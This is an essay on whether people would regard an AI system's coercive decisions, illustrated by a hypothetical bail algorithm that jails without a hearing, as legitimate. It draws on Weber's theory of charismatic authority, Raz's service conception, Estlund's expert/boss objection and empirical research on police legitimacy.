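# Would People Accept AI Authority Without Due Process?

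## The question, and what would count as an answer

In politics and law, legitimacy separates the rightful exercise of power from mere force. Sociologists, lawyers and philosophers have long studied where kings, courts and police forces get it. The same question now arises about automated systems, which play a part in decisions about loans, school places, medical care and release before trial. In particular, if people came to think that an AI system judged better than any official, would they regard its orders as rightful even when it gave them no hearing, reasons or appeal?

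In a hypothetical case, police arrest a man and charge him with a serious crime. A court would normally decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail, but here an algorithm decides. It predicts which defendants will flee, and it is known to be accurate. Of every hundred people it marks as likely to flee, ninety-five would do so if released. It marks this man, so he stays in jail. Nobody hears his side or tells him why, and he cannot appeal. The question is whether he, or the public, would think the algorithm had the right to jail him.

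The bail case is invented, but it is close to current practice. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, discuss COMPAS, a commercial program whose risk scores judges can rely on when they decide whether to detain someone before trial. A judge still makes the order when COMPAS is used, whereas the bail case removes the judge.

### Authority, coercion and legitimacy

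A coercive decision takes effect whether or not the person agrees to it. Jail is the clearest example, but fines and the loss of a benefit are also coercive. A robber can coerce too, so authority must be more than the power to coerce.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority. So does the algorithm's forecast, since anyone who wants to know whether the man will run would do well to consult it. The order to hold him is a claim to practical authority, which skill at forecasting does not obviously supply. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, whom the entry quotes, held that to obey is to do what someone tells you "because he tells you to do it". On this view, the reason to comply is the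 source of the order, not its merits. This affects how to read the evidence, because a member of the public who supports the detention on the grounds that she too thinks the man would run has only agreed with a forecast. She recognises the algorithm's practical authority if she thinks its order is binding even when she doubts that it is right.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief among people subject to an authority that it has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. An authority has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, whatever those people believe. The German sociologist Max Weber studied the belief, and in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) he sorted systems of authority by whether it rests on law, tradition or a leader's exceptional gifts. Philosophers mostly ask the normative question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's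 *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some take it to be about when coercive power is justified, and others about who holds a right to rule. Many accept that a state can be an effective authority, with orders that people generally follow, and still lack that right.

Stone and Mittelstadt follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in dividing the normative question into who holds a power, how they use it and what they use it for. To answer the first, one must explain why Magistrate Smith may set a man's bail when Joe from down the road may not. They think accuracy does not explain this, because it describes how well someone would use the power. In their comparison, a person who would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does still has no right to take over the accounts. Other theorists hold that good enough results can justify power by themselves. On either view, a public poll could not settle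 the normative question.

Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. The public might approve of the man's detention when nobody had the right to order it, or resent it when somebody did. Stone and Mittelstadt think mistaken approval is especially likely with automated systems, because these look objective, their owners often keep the workings secret, and people seldom re-examine an institution that has become part of daily life. Companies can also receive mistaken approval, as Volkswagen and Enron did until their misconduct came out.

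Perceived legitimacy is still worth studying in its own right because it has practical consequences. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri writes of "AI authorities" that already shape policing and public services. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), he argues that without a widespread belief that power is rightful, compliance comes to depend on constant surveillance and the threat of force. He cites the political theorist David Beetham, who thought such regimes costly to run and liable to collapse quickly. Beetham also held that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs could justify it, which is a stricter test than whether they call it legitimate. The man's neighbour may tell a pollster that the algorithm was within its rights and also believe that, in general, nobody should go to jail unheard. Her answer would then be a poor guide to what she would think after a little reflection.

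### What the man did not get

Procedural accountability is the set of duties that let a person challenge a decision: notice, a hearing, reasons, an appeal and an official who must answer for the result. American lawyers call most of this due process. According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, its core is notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal, and the decision-maker should also state reasons and the evidence behind them. In 1975 Judge Henry Friendly drew up a fuller list for government agencies, reproduced by Ballotpedia, which includes the rights to call witnesses, to know the opposing evidence, to cross-examine opposing witnesses and to have a lawyer.

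Bail law shows how much lawful detention depends on procedure. In *U.S. v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants before trial. Even the defendants conceded that the government may jail someone who is likely to flee, so the man in the bail case is held on an ordinary ground. But he lacks every safeguard the Court listed when it found the statute's procedures sufficient. Under the statute, a defendant had counsel, could testify and could cross-examine witnesses. The government had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. The judge had to give written findings and reasons, and a higher court could review the decision immediately.

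The Court described these procedures as "specifically designed to further the accuracy of that determination". Justia's commentary likewise says that due process protects people from "mistaken or unjustified" losses of life, liberty or property, and leaves the government free to impose justified ones. If hearings exist to prevent mistakes, and a machine makes fewer mistakes than any hearing, it is unclear what the man has lost by not having a hearing.

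One reply is that he may be one of the five in a hundred who would have stayed. He might have information the algorithm lacks, such as that the one-way ticket in his name was for his brother, and a hearing would let him present it. Another reply is that accuracy is not the only purpose of due process. The Supreme Court has also valued a neutral tribunal because it preserves "both the appearance and reality of fairness". But American law has not required such procedure in every case. *Salerno* cites an earlier decision that approved the detention of enemy aliens in wartime without court review.

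### Three kinds of wisdom

Perceived wisdom is the belief that a decision-maker judges better than others. In the bail case, it could mean belief in the algorithm's accuracy, impartiality or moral insight.

Accuracy here means being right in ninety-five cases out of a hundred. The public has to take even this figure on trust, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed his trial. The figure must come from defendants who were released before trial.

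Impartiality means that two defendants with the same record get the same answer, whoever they are. It is different from accuracy. The algorithm might be right ninety-five times in a hundred and still flag people from one neighbourhood whose records would get anyone else released. A rule that jailed every defendant would be impartial but would predict nothing.

Moral insight means knowing what to do with the forecast, such as deciding whether ninety-five correct detentions are worth five wrong ones, or whether it should count that the man looks after a sick mother. An error rate can't settle these questions. Stone and Mittelstadt make this point about predictions of reoffending, where reasonable people disagree over how to weigh the wrongly jailed against the wrongly freed.

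Researchers can easily measure one of these and report another. A researcher who tells participants how often an algorithm errs has tested the effect of accuracy, even if the resulting article is about trust or wisdom. If people in that study still wanted a hearing, they might nonetheless give it up for a system they thought morally wiser than any judge. If they were content to go without a hearing, they might feel that way only about questions they regard as matters of fact.

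### Five meanings of acceptance

To say that people "accept" the algorithm's decision could mean any of the following.

1. They rate the procedure fair. A survey respondent reads about the man and gives the algorithm five out of seven.
2. They feel obliged to obey. The man thinks he ought to stay in jail because the system ordered it, and would think so if someone left the door open.
3. They choose the machine over a human. Someone offers the man the algorithm or a magistrate, and he picks the algorithm.
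4. They comply. He goes to the cell without a struggle.
5. They do not protest. He files no complaint, and no crowd gathers outside the jail.

Only the sense of obligation comes close to perceived legitimacy as defined above, and even that has to be interpreted carefully. The man could think the procedure is disgraceful and still feel bound by it, as people do with laws they dislike. His neighbour could think it is fair because it treats everyone alike, but still believe a machine has no right to jail anyone.

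The man's choice depends on the alternative. He may pick the algorithm because Magistrate Smith jails nearly everyone. In that case he wants better odds of release, and what looks like respect for the algorithm is a response to outcome favourability, which is how far a decision gives a person what he wants. Offering him the choice also gives him a say in how his case goes, which he didn't have in the bail case as first described.

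Compliance is even weaker evidence of acceptance when guards enforce the order. Weber wrote that people may feign loyalty, obey out of self-interest, or submit because they are helpless and have no acceptable alternative. He added that when rulers are sure enough of their staff and their subjects are helpless enough, the rulers may not even claim legitimacy. What the staff believe still matters in such a system. In the bail case, this suggests that the jailers' opinion of the algorithm could count for more than the prisoner's.

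Silence is the least informative evidence of acceptance. The algorithm's record will contain no successful appeals, because there is nowhere to appeal to. David Hume argued against treating staying in a country as consent to its government. He imagined a man who has been carried aboard a ship against his will and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying on board does not mean he consents to the captain's authority. The silence of the man in the cell also meets none of the conditions that the philosopher A. John Simmons, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets for counting silence as consent: everyone must understand it that way, it must be clear how and when to object, and objecting must be neither difficult nor ruinous.

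Research on the police has had the same problem. Many studies measure legitimacy by asking people whether they have a duty to obey officers. In a talk described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Thinking about 'Re-thinking Police Legitimacy'* (2015), the criminologist Justice Tankebe objected that people might say yes out of fear or "dull compulsion", a resigned sense that they have no choice. Posch, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Truly free consent?*, later used data from a Scottish policing trial and found that feeling morally obliged to obey is separate from feeling merely compelled to. The sense of moral duty responded to how fairly the police behaved, while the sense of compulsion hardly changed. *Measuring normative obligation to obey the police* reports a similar split in an online survey of 1,509 people. Questions about obligation can therefore be useful if researchers also ask why people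 feel obliged.

Studies often don't measure whether people accept an authority, or they ask about something else. In *Norms, Normativity and the Legitimacy of Justice Institutions*, Jackson (2018) counted five ways scholars had measured police legitimacy. Two large cross-national studies, one of Africa and one of Asia, defined it as a willingness to defer to the police but measured it with a single question about trust or confidence. Trust is a poor substitute for deference because a person can trust an algorithm to be right about someone and still feel no duty to defer to it.

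### Two predictions and the evidence for them

One prediction is that people will accept good judgement as a substitute for procedure, so those who think the system is wise will regard the man's detention as rightful even though he had no hearing. The other is that people will agree the system is wise but still deny that it may detain him without a hearing.

A finding that people prefer accurate algorithms to inaccurate ones fits both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the system's wisdom and the procedure in the same study. Suppose people score legitimacy out of seven, and removing the hearing lowers a mediocre system's score by two points. If removing it barely lowers the score of a system they think wise, wisdom has replaced the hearing. If the wise system also loses two points, its wisdom may still make up the loss by raising its overall score, but people still miss the hearing.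 It also matters who gives the scores, because the public can comfortably admire an accurate system, while the man cannot if he is one of the five.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. History and sociology show what people have obeyed without due process, though their rulers were human. Philosophical argument can show whether wisdom gives a right to rule, but not whether people think it does. Research on police and courts deals with real coercion and can show how much fair procedure matters to people when a human holds the power. A vignette experiment, in which people rate a short description of a case whose details the researcher varies at random, can isolate the effect of a hearing or an error rate, but the consequences are hypothetical. Experiments with binding decisions have real stakes, usually a small sum of money. Surveys cover whole populations but record only what people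 say they would prefer. The record of automated systems in use has the highest stakes, but it is also where errors, missing procedure and the silence of people with nowhere to complain are hardest to separate.

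## Weber on authority that rests on exceptional gifts

Weber described a form of authority that involves no hearing, no reasons and no appeal. Prophets, war heroes and other leaders hold it because their followers believe they have exceptional gifts. It would be the closest historical precedent if people obeyed an AI system because they thought it wiser than any official. Weber set out the idea in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* is an English translation of its first part.

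### Law, tradition and charisma

Weber distinguished three types of authority. Legal-rational authority rests on belief in properly made rules and in the right of officeholders to give orders under them. Traditional authority rests on the belief that old customs are sacred and entitle a particular person to rule. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to someone's exceptional holiness, heroism or character.

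Weber's types of authority differ in what a person thinks she is obeying. A taxpayer obeys the law, and has to obey the tax inspector only within the inspector's official powers. A chief's subject is loyal to the chief himself, within the limits of custom. A disciple obeys the prophet because she trusts him. Weber did not expect to find any type in pure form. For example, a president who won office through personal appeal may govern through an ordinary civil service.

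Legal-rational authority provides most of what the man in the bail case lacks. Its officials have defined powers, keep written records and answer to superiors. In the fuller English translation, *Economy and Society* (1978), Weber adds that people can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. A traditional chief can grant favours as he pleases, but custom still restrains him, and subjects who resist accuse him of breaking it. A charismatic leader has no superior and is not bound by custom.

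### Recognition and proof

Weber took the word "charisma", meaning a gift of grace, from early Christian writing. He used it for a quality that leads others to treat someone as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers". His examples include people with a reputation for legal or healing wisdom, so perceived wisdom can be a source of charisma. The definition doesn't require the gift to be real, and Weber included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while allowing that he might have been a swindler.

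Pure charisma has no formal rules or precedents. The leader decides each case afresh, and followers originally took his judgements for revelations. He picks helpers for their own gifts and sends them on missions as he sees fit. These helpers have no fixed powers, salaries or ranks, so a follower with a grievance has nobody to take it to. When two leaders both claim charisma, only a contest of magic or combat can settle the matter.

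A leader has charismatic authority only while followers recognise his gift. They do so freely, because of some proof, originally a miracle. But they see recognising him as a duty rather than as granting him anything, and think that anyone who refuses is at fault. Talcott Parsons, who edited and introduced Weber's text, contrasted this with democratic consent. If a charismatic movement takes a vote, the majority prevails only because members think it has found the correct answer. A person who felt this way about the bail algorithm would see no point in a hearing, and might think that a defendant who asked for one was refusing to face the truth.

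A leader has to keep proving his gifts. If he goes without success for long, he is likely to lose his authority, "above all if his leadership fails to benefit his followers". One of Weber's examples is the Chinese emperor. A lost war, a drought or a flood could force him to do public penance or even to abdicate, because it showed that he lacked the quality that made him the Son of Heaven. Weber argued from examples like this and did not count the leaders who failed but kept their followers.

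For an AI system, the obvious proof would be a record of correct decisions. In the bail case, that record shows mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions, so an algorithm that jailed far too many people could look almost infallible. The algorithm may make the man's neighbour feel safer, but it does nothing for the man it jails. On Weber's account, she should therefore go on believing in its gift for longer than he does.

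### How charisma turns into an institution

Weber thought that pure charisma could exist only at the beginning of a movement. Followers want the community to last. The leader's helpers want this even more, because they have been living on gifts or plunder, often without a normal family life, and would like a secure position. These interests become obvious when the leader dies or disappears. Someone must replace him, and the group needs a reason to obey a person who has worked no miracles. In routinization, the group finds such a reason and settles into custom, office or rules.

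Weber listed six ways of finding a successor.

| How the group finds a successor | One of Weber's examples | What makes the successor legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| It searches for someone with particular signs | The Dalai Lama | He has the signs |
| It consults oracles, draws lots or seeks some other divine judgement | King Saul | People accept the technique |
| The old leader names him | Early Roman magistrates | The leader's act of naming him |
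| The leader's staff name him and the community recognises him | Western kings and bishops at their coronation | The staff chose correctly and followed the proper forms |
| He inherits the position | Hereditary monarchs | His place in the line of descent |
| A ritual passes the gift to him | Anointed priests | People believe that the ritual works |

In each case, people judge the successor at least partly by how he came to the position. Weber noted that a ruler who inherits his position may have no personal charisma.

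Choosing a ruler by oracle or by lot is especially relevant to AI. Drawing lots produces no reasons, but people may accept the winner because they accept the method. Weber called this a form of legalization, since authority now depends on a procedure. Similarly, if a new AI model took over bail decisions because it had scored highest on a standard test, people could obey it without finding it remarkable, as long as they believed in the test. However, Weber's list covers only the choice of a ruler, not decisions about who goes to jail.

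When a gift is transferred by ritual, it can become what Weber called charisma of office, which belongs to the position, whoever holds it. In the early Church, only certain martyrs and ascetics could absolve mortal sins, a power they had because of who they were. The power later passed to the office of bishop or priest, so an unimpressive priest could absolve sinners as well as a saintly one. This arrangement caused conflict for centuries. The Quakers, for example, sneered at the "hireling", a preacher whose authority came from his post.

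The movement's staff and finances change as well. New helpers have to go through training or tests. Gifts become taxes or fees, and disciples become priests or officials. None of this guarantees ordinary people a right of appeal. Weber thought a charismatic mission was much more likely to turn into a traditional ruler's household service than into a bureaucracy, which he found mainly in the ancient Mediterranean and the modern West.

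### Awe at machines

Weber wrote about people, but *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) applies his theory of disenchantment to how people talk about AI. Weber thought modern science had driven out magic by convincing people that they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Most people cannot explain how a given machine works, but they assume that an expert can. Deep learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in large amounts of data, upsets that assumption because experts cannot fully explain why it works so well, even though it is pure calculation. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "still a kind of magic". Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk of AI as both magical and uncannily accurate.

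Campolo and Crawford give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game left Lee "speechless", and a reporter for *Wired* wrote that machines were now capable of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo had learned from a huge collection of past games and found the move by mathematical optimisation.

Campolo and Crawford's other main example is closer to a coercive decision, because it involves a machine classifying people. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a program could tell from photographs whether men were gay or straight 81% of the time, against 61% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski could not say how the program did it, but they concluded that faces contain more information about sexuality than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that a high score had taken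 the place of an explanation. They think the same attitude threatens due process, because a person cannot easily dispute a widely believed prediction that nobody can explain. It also lets designers claim, when something goes wrong, that they could not have known.

This resembles Weber's charisma because the accuracy serves as proof of a gift, and the mystery makes that gift seem out of ordinary people's reach. But the evidence consists of what researchers, executives and journalists have said about AI, and it does not show that anyone subject to such a system felt a duty to obey it. A person can marvel at an AI's move in Go without accepting its order to jail someone. The talk of magic has continued since 2020, and *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes companies and others increasingly promoting AI as magical, which hides the developers' responsibility for what it does.

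Morgan Ames, in *Charismatic Technology* (2015), applied Weber's term to an object. Her example is the XO, a small green laptop that the One Laptop per Child project designed for children in poor countries. The project promised a hand crank for charging it, but no working prototype had one. The promised price was $100, but it never fell below $188. The project hoped to put hundreds of millions of laptops into use and sold about 2.5 million. Supporters stayed devoted anyway, and journalists were still mentioning the crank years later.

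Ames concludes that a technology can keep its charisma when its promises fail, whereas Weber expected failure to destroy charisma. She argues that people love such objects for their promises, which appeal to beliefs they already hold. The XO laptop's developers believed that tinkering with computers had made them who they were, and they still believed it after the laptops' screens broke. Weber's prophet overturns the established order, but Ames thinks charismatic technologies mostly reinforce it.

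However, nobody had to obey the laptop, and its admirers were largely programmers, donors and journalists, who lost little when it broke. A defendant wrongly jailed because of an algorithm has a much better reason to stop believing in it. It is also unclear how much of the devotion was to the machine rather than to the project's charismatic leaders, Nicholas Negroponte and Seymour Papert. *Algorithmic Authority* (2022) raises a similar possibility about Bitcoin, whose users speak of its creator in religious language that lends the currency charisma "by proxy". People who seem to revere an AI system may likewise revere the company or the scientists behind it.

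### An official without an office

Weber defined charisma as a quality of "an individual personality", and Parsons observed that in Weber's account of authority the charismatic figure is always an individual leader. The bail algorithm has no life story and has never risked anything for anyone. A chatbot with a name and a steady manner is more like a person, but it talks to huge numbers of people at once, and its maker can change it overnight.

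Weber's description of the bureaucrat fits an algorithm much better. The ideal official acts "without regard for persons" and treats everyone in the same situation the same way. Weber thought bureaucracy improves as it removes love, hatred and everything else that can't be calculated. He also described it as control based on knowledge. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) treats AI in government as a continuation of what he called rationalization, the long process in which rules based on logic and efficiency replace traditional beliefs.

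People also obeyed machines before AI. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether legitimacy depends on technology, and points out that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago. Drivers stop at a red light without a hearing. They are obeying the traffic law that the light applies, and they do not think the light is wise. But every driver knows the rule a traffic light follows, and a driver fined for running a red light can usually contest the fine.

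The bail algorithm offers neither of these. It is as impersonal as Weber's official, but the man cannot learn its rules, read its file on him or appeal to its superior. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues more generally that when people accept an AI system's outputs as objective and efficient, they extend legal-rational authority to it without the accountability that Weber's framework assumes. The paper calls the foundations of this authority "brittle". One possible reason is that people who think of an algorithm as a kind of official may assume that someone can overrule it, and might stop accepting its authority if they need to appeal and find that they can't.

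Some recent work concludes that algorithmic rule needs its own category. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) adds "rational-technical authority", whose legitimacy rests on statistical optimisation and claims of objectivity, and "agentic-technical authority", for AI agents that plan and act partly on their own, which spreads responsibility across people and machines. These categories describe the bail algorithm better than Weber's do, but they don't establish that people regard such a system as rightful.

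*From Legal-Rational Authority to Algorithmic Rational Authority*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, studies people governed by an algorithm, using interviews with 24 YouTube creators and an analysis of discussions in their online communities. YouTube's algorithms affect how many people see a creator's videos, but their rules are opaque and their results unpredictable. By Weber's standards this should undermine belief in the system, since bureaucracy relies on stable rules that people can know. The paper instead identifies three ways in which creators' grievances lose their force, all of which direct blame away from the platform: individualization, externalization and structuralization. The creators' ideas about what makes the system rational also leave them sceptical that more transparency would help.

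This is the best sign in the sociological work that people can regard an algorithm as legitimate without clear rules or reasons. But the study was small, and its participants signed up to the platform and can leave it, though they may lose their income if they do. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private companies with this kind of public-facing power need public recognition just as governments do. However, YouTube cannot jail anyone, and a creator who blames herself for a bad month on the platform might not blame herself for being jailed.

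### Whether belief is enough

All of these accounts follow Weber in treating legitimacy as a belief. Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), objects that this leaves out most of what makes power legitimate. As GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* summarises him, Weber's three categories are all types of belief, and belief is one component of legitimacy. Beetham sets three tests for legitimate power. It must follow established rules, it must be justifiable by people's own beliefs, and there must be evidence that its subjects consent to it.

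Suppose everyone in the man's town is in awe of the bail algorithm. Weber would say it has charismatic authority there, or something close to it. It might still fail every one of Beetham's tests. Perhaps no law gives it the power to detain people. The townspeople, like the man's neighbour, may hold principles that condemn it. And nobody has done anything that counts as consenting to it. Beetham meant this as a point about explanation as well as morality. He thought a theory could predict what would happen to power only by examining its justification.

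A defender of Weber can reply that people act on the beliefs they have, including badly founded ones. The townspeople's awe is a better guide to whether they will obey than the defects in the algorithm's legal basis. Belief also has some moral weight, because it spares people the surveillance and force that Abiri warned of. And researchers can measure belief without first settling what justice requires.

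Consent is hard to measure. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which he and his colleagues let participants pay for a say in which charity would receive their taxes. Participants paid more when the say was larger, and they evaded less tax. The researchers concluded that participants were mainly buying the result they wanted, rather than supporting participation in its own right, because most correctly expected other people to favour charities they liked too.

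Weber's definition suits the question of whether people would see AI authority as legitimate. Beetham's objection matters for how long they would keep seeing it that way. If their awe of the AI conflicts with their other principles, it may not last past the first case that makes the conflict obvious.

### What evidence could test

If AI authority is charismatic, Weber's account suggests that it should differ from the authority of an office in three ways.

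The clearest test is a visible failure. Suppose the algorithm releases a defendant who flees abroad, and the story is in the news for weeks. If the algorithm's authority is charismatic, people should begin to doubt its right to detain anyone, and their doubt should grow as failures continue. If its authority is legal-rational, they should complain about the decision but still accept the system, as they accept a court after a higher court overturns one of its judgments. If Ames is right, admirers will hardly react. Researchers would have to ask separately how accurate people think the algorithm is and whether they feel obliged to accept its decisions. Lowering an estimate of its accuracy from 95% to 94% is an ordinary response to new evidence, but someone whose sense of duty collapses after one error in many thousands was probably treating the algorithm's success as a sign of an exceptional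 gift.

Developers routinely replace a model with its successor, which provides another test. If people are devoted to a particular model, a new one should start with less authority, even if it scores higher, and should have to prove itself. If the authority belongs to the office, the new model should inherit all of it, as a new priest does. People might also care mainly about how the new model was selected. To test this, researchers could tell some participants that it had won an independent test, and tell others only that the company had switched. Ames found that enthusiasm moves on to the latest technology, which suggests that the new model could even begin with more authority than the old one ever had.

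The slowest test is whether authority that began in awe comes to rest on rules and offices. Weber would expect the companies that sell the system and the officials who run it to bring this about, because they have a stake in it. Over some years, licences, manuals and trained operators should appear, and more people should say that they obey the system because it is the authorised one. Radio in the United States changed in a similar way. Enthusiasts in the 1920s expected it to educate the masses and purify politics, but by the 1930s it was an ordinary business.

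Awe could also become tradition, which Parsons thought the more likely outcome for charismatic movements because tradition is more stable. People would then obey the algorithm because bail had worked that way for as long as they could remember, even if nobody had ever added a hearing. To tell the two outcomes apart, researchers would have to ask the same people over many years why they obey. New rules would not be enough evidence, since a legislature can impose a right of appeal on a system that nobody ever revered.

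## Is being right enough to have a right to rule?

The townspeople's awe might be deserved. If the algorithm judges better than any magistrate, perhaps that alone gives it a right to their obedience. The best argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. According to Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017), Raz's "service conception" is the most influential theory of legitimate authority.

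### Authority as a service

Raz thinks that authorities exist to serve their subjects by helping them act on reasons they already have. His normal justification thesis is that an authority is legitimate for someone if trying to follow its orders would help her act on those reasons better than relying on her own judgement would.

Suppose a ranger closes ski slopes when an avalanche is likely. A skier already has a reason to avoid avalanches, and she would avoid more of them by respecting the closures than by studying the snow herself. On Raz's view, the closures bind her even when the snow looks firm to her. She should let the ranger's order replace her own opinion of the snow rather than weigh one against the other, because the order gives her what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

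Suppose the skier is right about 70 slopes in 100 and the ranger about 95. If she overrules him whenever they disagree, she always follows her own judgment and is still right about only 70. Unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about, she benefits from his skill only by deferring when she thinks he is wrong. Raz uses this reasoning to get from skill at forecasting to practical authority.

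Kirby describes two further conditions: the matter must be one where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself, and the authority's orders must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. None of the conditions requires a hearing or an appeal, and Raz gave consent only a marginal role. An AI system that met them would have a right to be obeyed, even without due process.

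### Raz's conditions in the bail case

The normal justification thesis concerns the reasons of the person who receives an order, and in the bail case the jailer receives an order too. His job gives him a reason to hold defendants who would flee and release the rest. He does this better by following the algorithm, so the algorithm seems to have authority over him.

It is harder to show that the algorithm has authority over the prisoner. If he would have fled, detention makes him meet his duty to stand trial. But if he is one of the five in a hundred who would have come to court anyway, detention does nothing to help him meet that duty. The algorithm might therefore have authority over the jailer but not over the man he locks up. A defender of the algorithm could reply that everyone has a reason to support a working bail system, and that every such system sometimes jails the wrong person. On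 this view, the man should obey because he has a duty to his town, which is a larger claim than that the algorithm predicts best what he will do.

The bail algorithm also falls short of the requirement to weigh the subject's reasons. It calculates the chance that the man will flee but doesn't consider his sick mother. An AI system that read his whole file and took her into account would come closer to meeting the requirement.

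Raz limits authority over matters that people should decide themselves because autonomy is valuable. People partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. A program that could predict happy marriages would still have no authority to order anyone to marry. Bail is different, since few people think a defendant should decide whether he goes to jail. But a town's residents might say that they should decide how many wrongful detentions to risk. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests theories of legitimacy on a hypothetical superintelligent authority. Raz's condition is about individuals, but the paper describes a similar principle for communities, that self-government can be valuable even where a higher body would govern more efficiently.

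Raz may have added a further condition. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority meets the other conditions. Kirby argues that this conflicts with Raz's defence of governments that act on true beliefs about the good life, since some citizens will not share those beliefs. If Raz keeps the condition, an AI system that judges better than everyone has no authority over people who cannot find out that it does.

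Rost thinks this condition is a serious problem for superintelligent authority. On Raz's account, people have to be able to assess an authority's record, even if they can't follow its reasoning. If the authority is far more capable than they are, they may not be able to assess its record either. How serious the problem is depends on the task. Anyone can check whether a released defendant came to court, however sophisticated the program that released him. It is much harder to check whether a system chose the best economic policy for the next thirty years or was right about a moral question.

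### "What makes you boss?"

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher David Estlund. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this settles who should rule. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he called the mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

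He meant the question seriously. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he agrees with Caplan that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would, and says bosses can be legitimate. He wants a principle that connects expertise to authority.

Raz and Estlund disagree about what could justify a right to rule. Raz thinks it depends on whether obedience would in fact help. Estlund thinks that a ground for coercing people must be one that all reasonable citizens could accept. Some citizens could reasonably doubt that economists or college graduates know best, and he thinks this is enough to defeat those groups' claim to rule, whether or not the doubts are correct.

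Estlund designed his argument to apply even to people who really are wiser than everyone else. He imagines a small group with exceptional moral and practical wisdom, each of whom knows better than any outsider what the state should do. He says it still does not obviously follow that everyone else has a duty to obey them. Some older objections are less robust. As Rost notes, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly because no group had shown the necessary competence, but a superintelligent system might.

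But Estlund's argument depends on reasonable doubt, and a good enough record could remove some of that doubt. If courts had spent twenty years comparing the bail algorithm's forecasts with what released defendants did, and the forecasts had proved accurate, it would be hard to reasonably doubt them. People could still reasonably doubt that the forecasts justify jailing five people who would have come to court. Estlund's argument is therefore much stronger when the case for an AI system's authority rests on moral insight than when it rests only on accuracy.

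Daniel Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion in *Authority and Expertise* without doubting that experts exist. In a divided society, he argues, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over everybody. This argument would not apply to a single AI system that everyone had good reason to trust, but it would apply to several competing systems that gave conflicting orders.

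Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply that rule by the well-informed does not have to rest on the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan's argument is about who should not have power, as the name "anti-authority tenet" suggests. He thinks that ignorant and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote.

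Brennan's idea is a real challenge when applied to bail. The man could complain about a magistrate who is wrong twice as often as the algorithm, because he too has an interest in not being jailed by someone incompetent. That is a reason to take the decision away from the magistrate, but it gives the algorithm a right to decide only if somebody must decide and no better candidate remains. A town could also keep the power itself and vote to authorise the algorithm, with the right to withdraw that authority. The algorithm's authority would then come from the vote, and its accuracy would be the town's reason for voting that way.

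*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, adds that the options may depend on who chooses. For example, a magistrate might release the man because his brother promises in open court to bring him back. If the brother would feel bound by a promise to a magistrate but not to a machine, the machine has fewer good options even though it forecasts better.

### Why Lazar wants explanations

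Lazar agrees with Estlund that competence does not confer a right to rule, and adds that people must be able to tell whether power is rightful. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems that exercise power by determining what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. Usually the people who control such a system hold the power. But Lazar thinks a system very likely holds power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control.

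He thinks power over others needs justification even when it does good, because it exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, makes them unequal, and denies them control over decisions about their common life. These objections remain even when good results outweigh them. Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate this with apartheid South Africa, where the state could permissibly enforce its law against murder even though the regime was illegitimate.

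A better algorithm weakens Lazar's first objection, because it wrongly interferes with people less often than a magistrate would. The philosopher Philip Pettit has a stricter idea of freedom, which Rost applies to AI. Pettit holds that a ruler with an uncontrolled power to interfere dominates people even if he never uses it, so a perfect record would not make them free. Lazar rejects that idea of freedom, so he has to rely mainly on equality and self-government to object to an excellent system.

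Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, says that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator "just because he's a dictator". The comparison with AI is imperfect because a dictator stands above other people, whereas a machine that nobody controlled would leave all humans equally subject to it. That might answer the complaint about inequality between people, but they would still not be governing themselves. Actual systems, however, have owners. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS can influence bail decisions in many places at once by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

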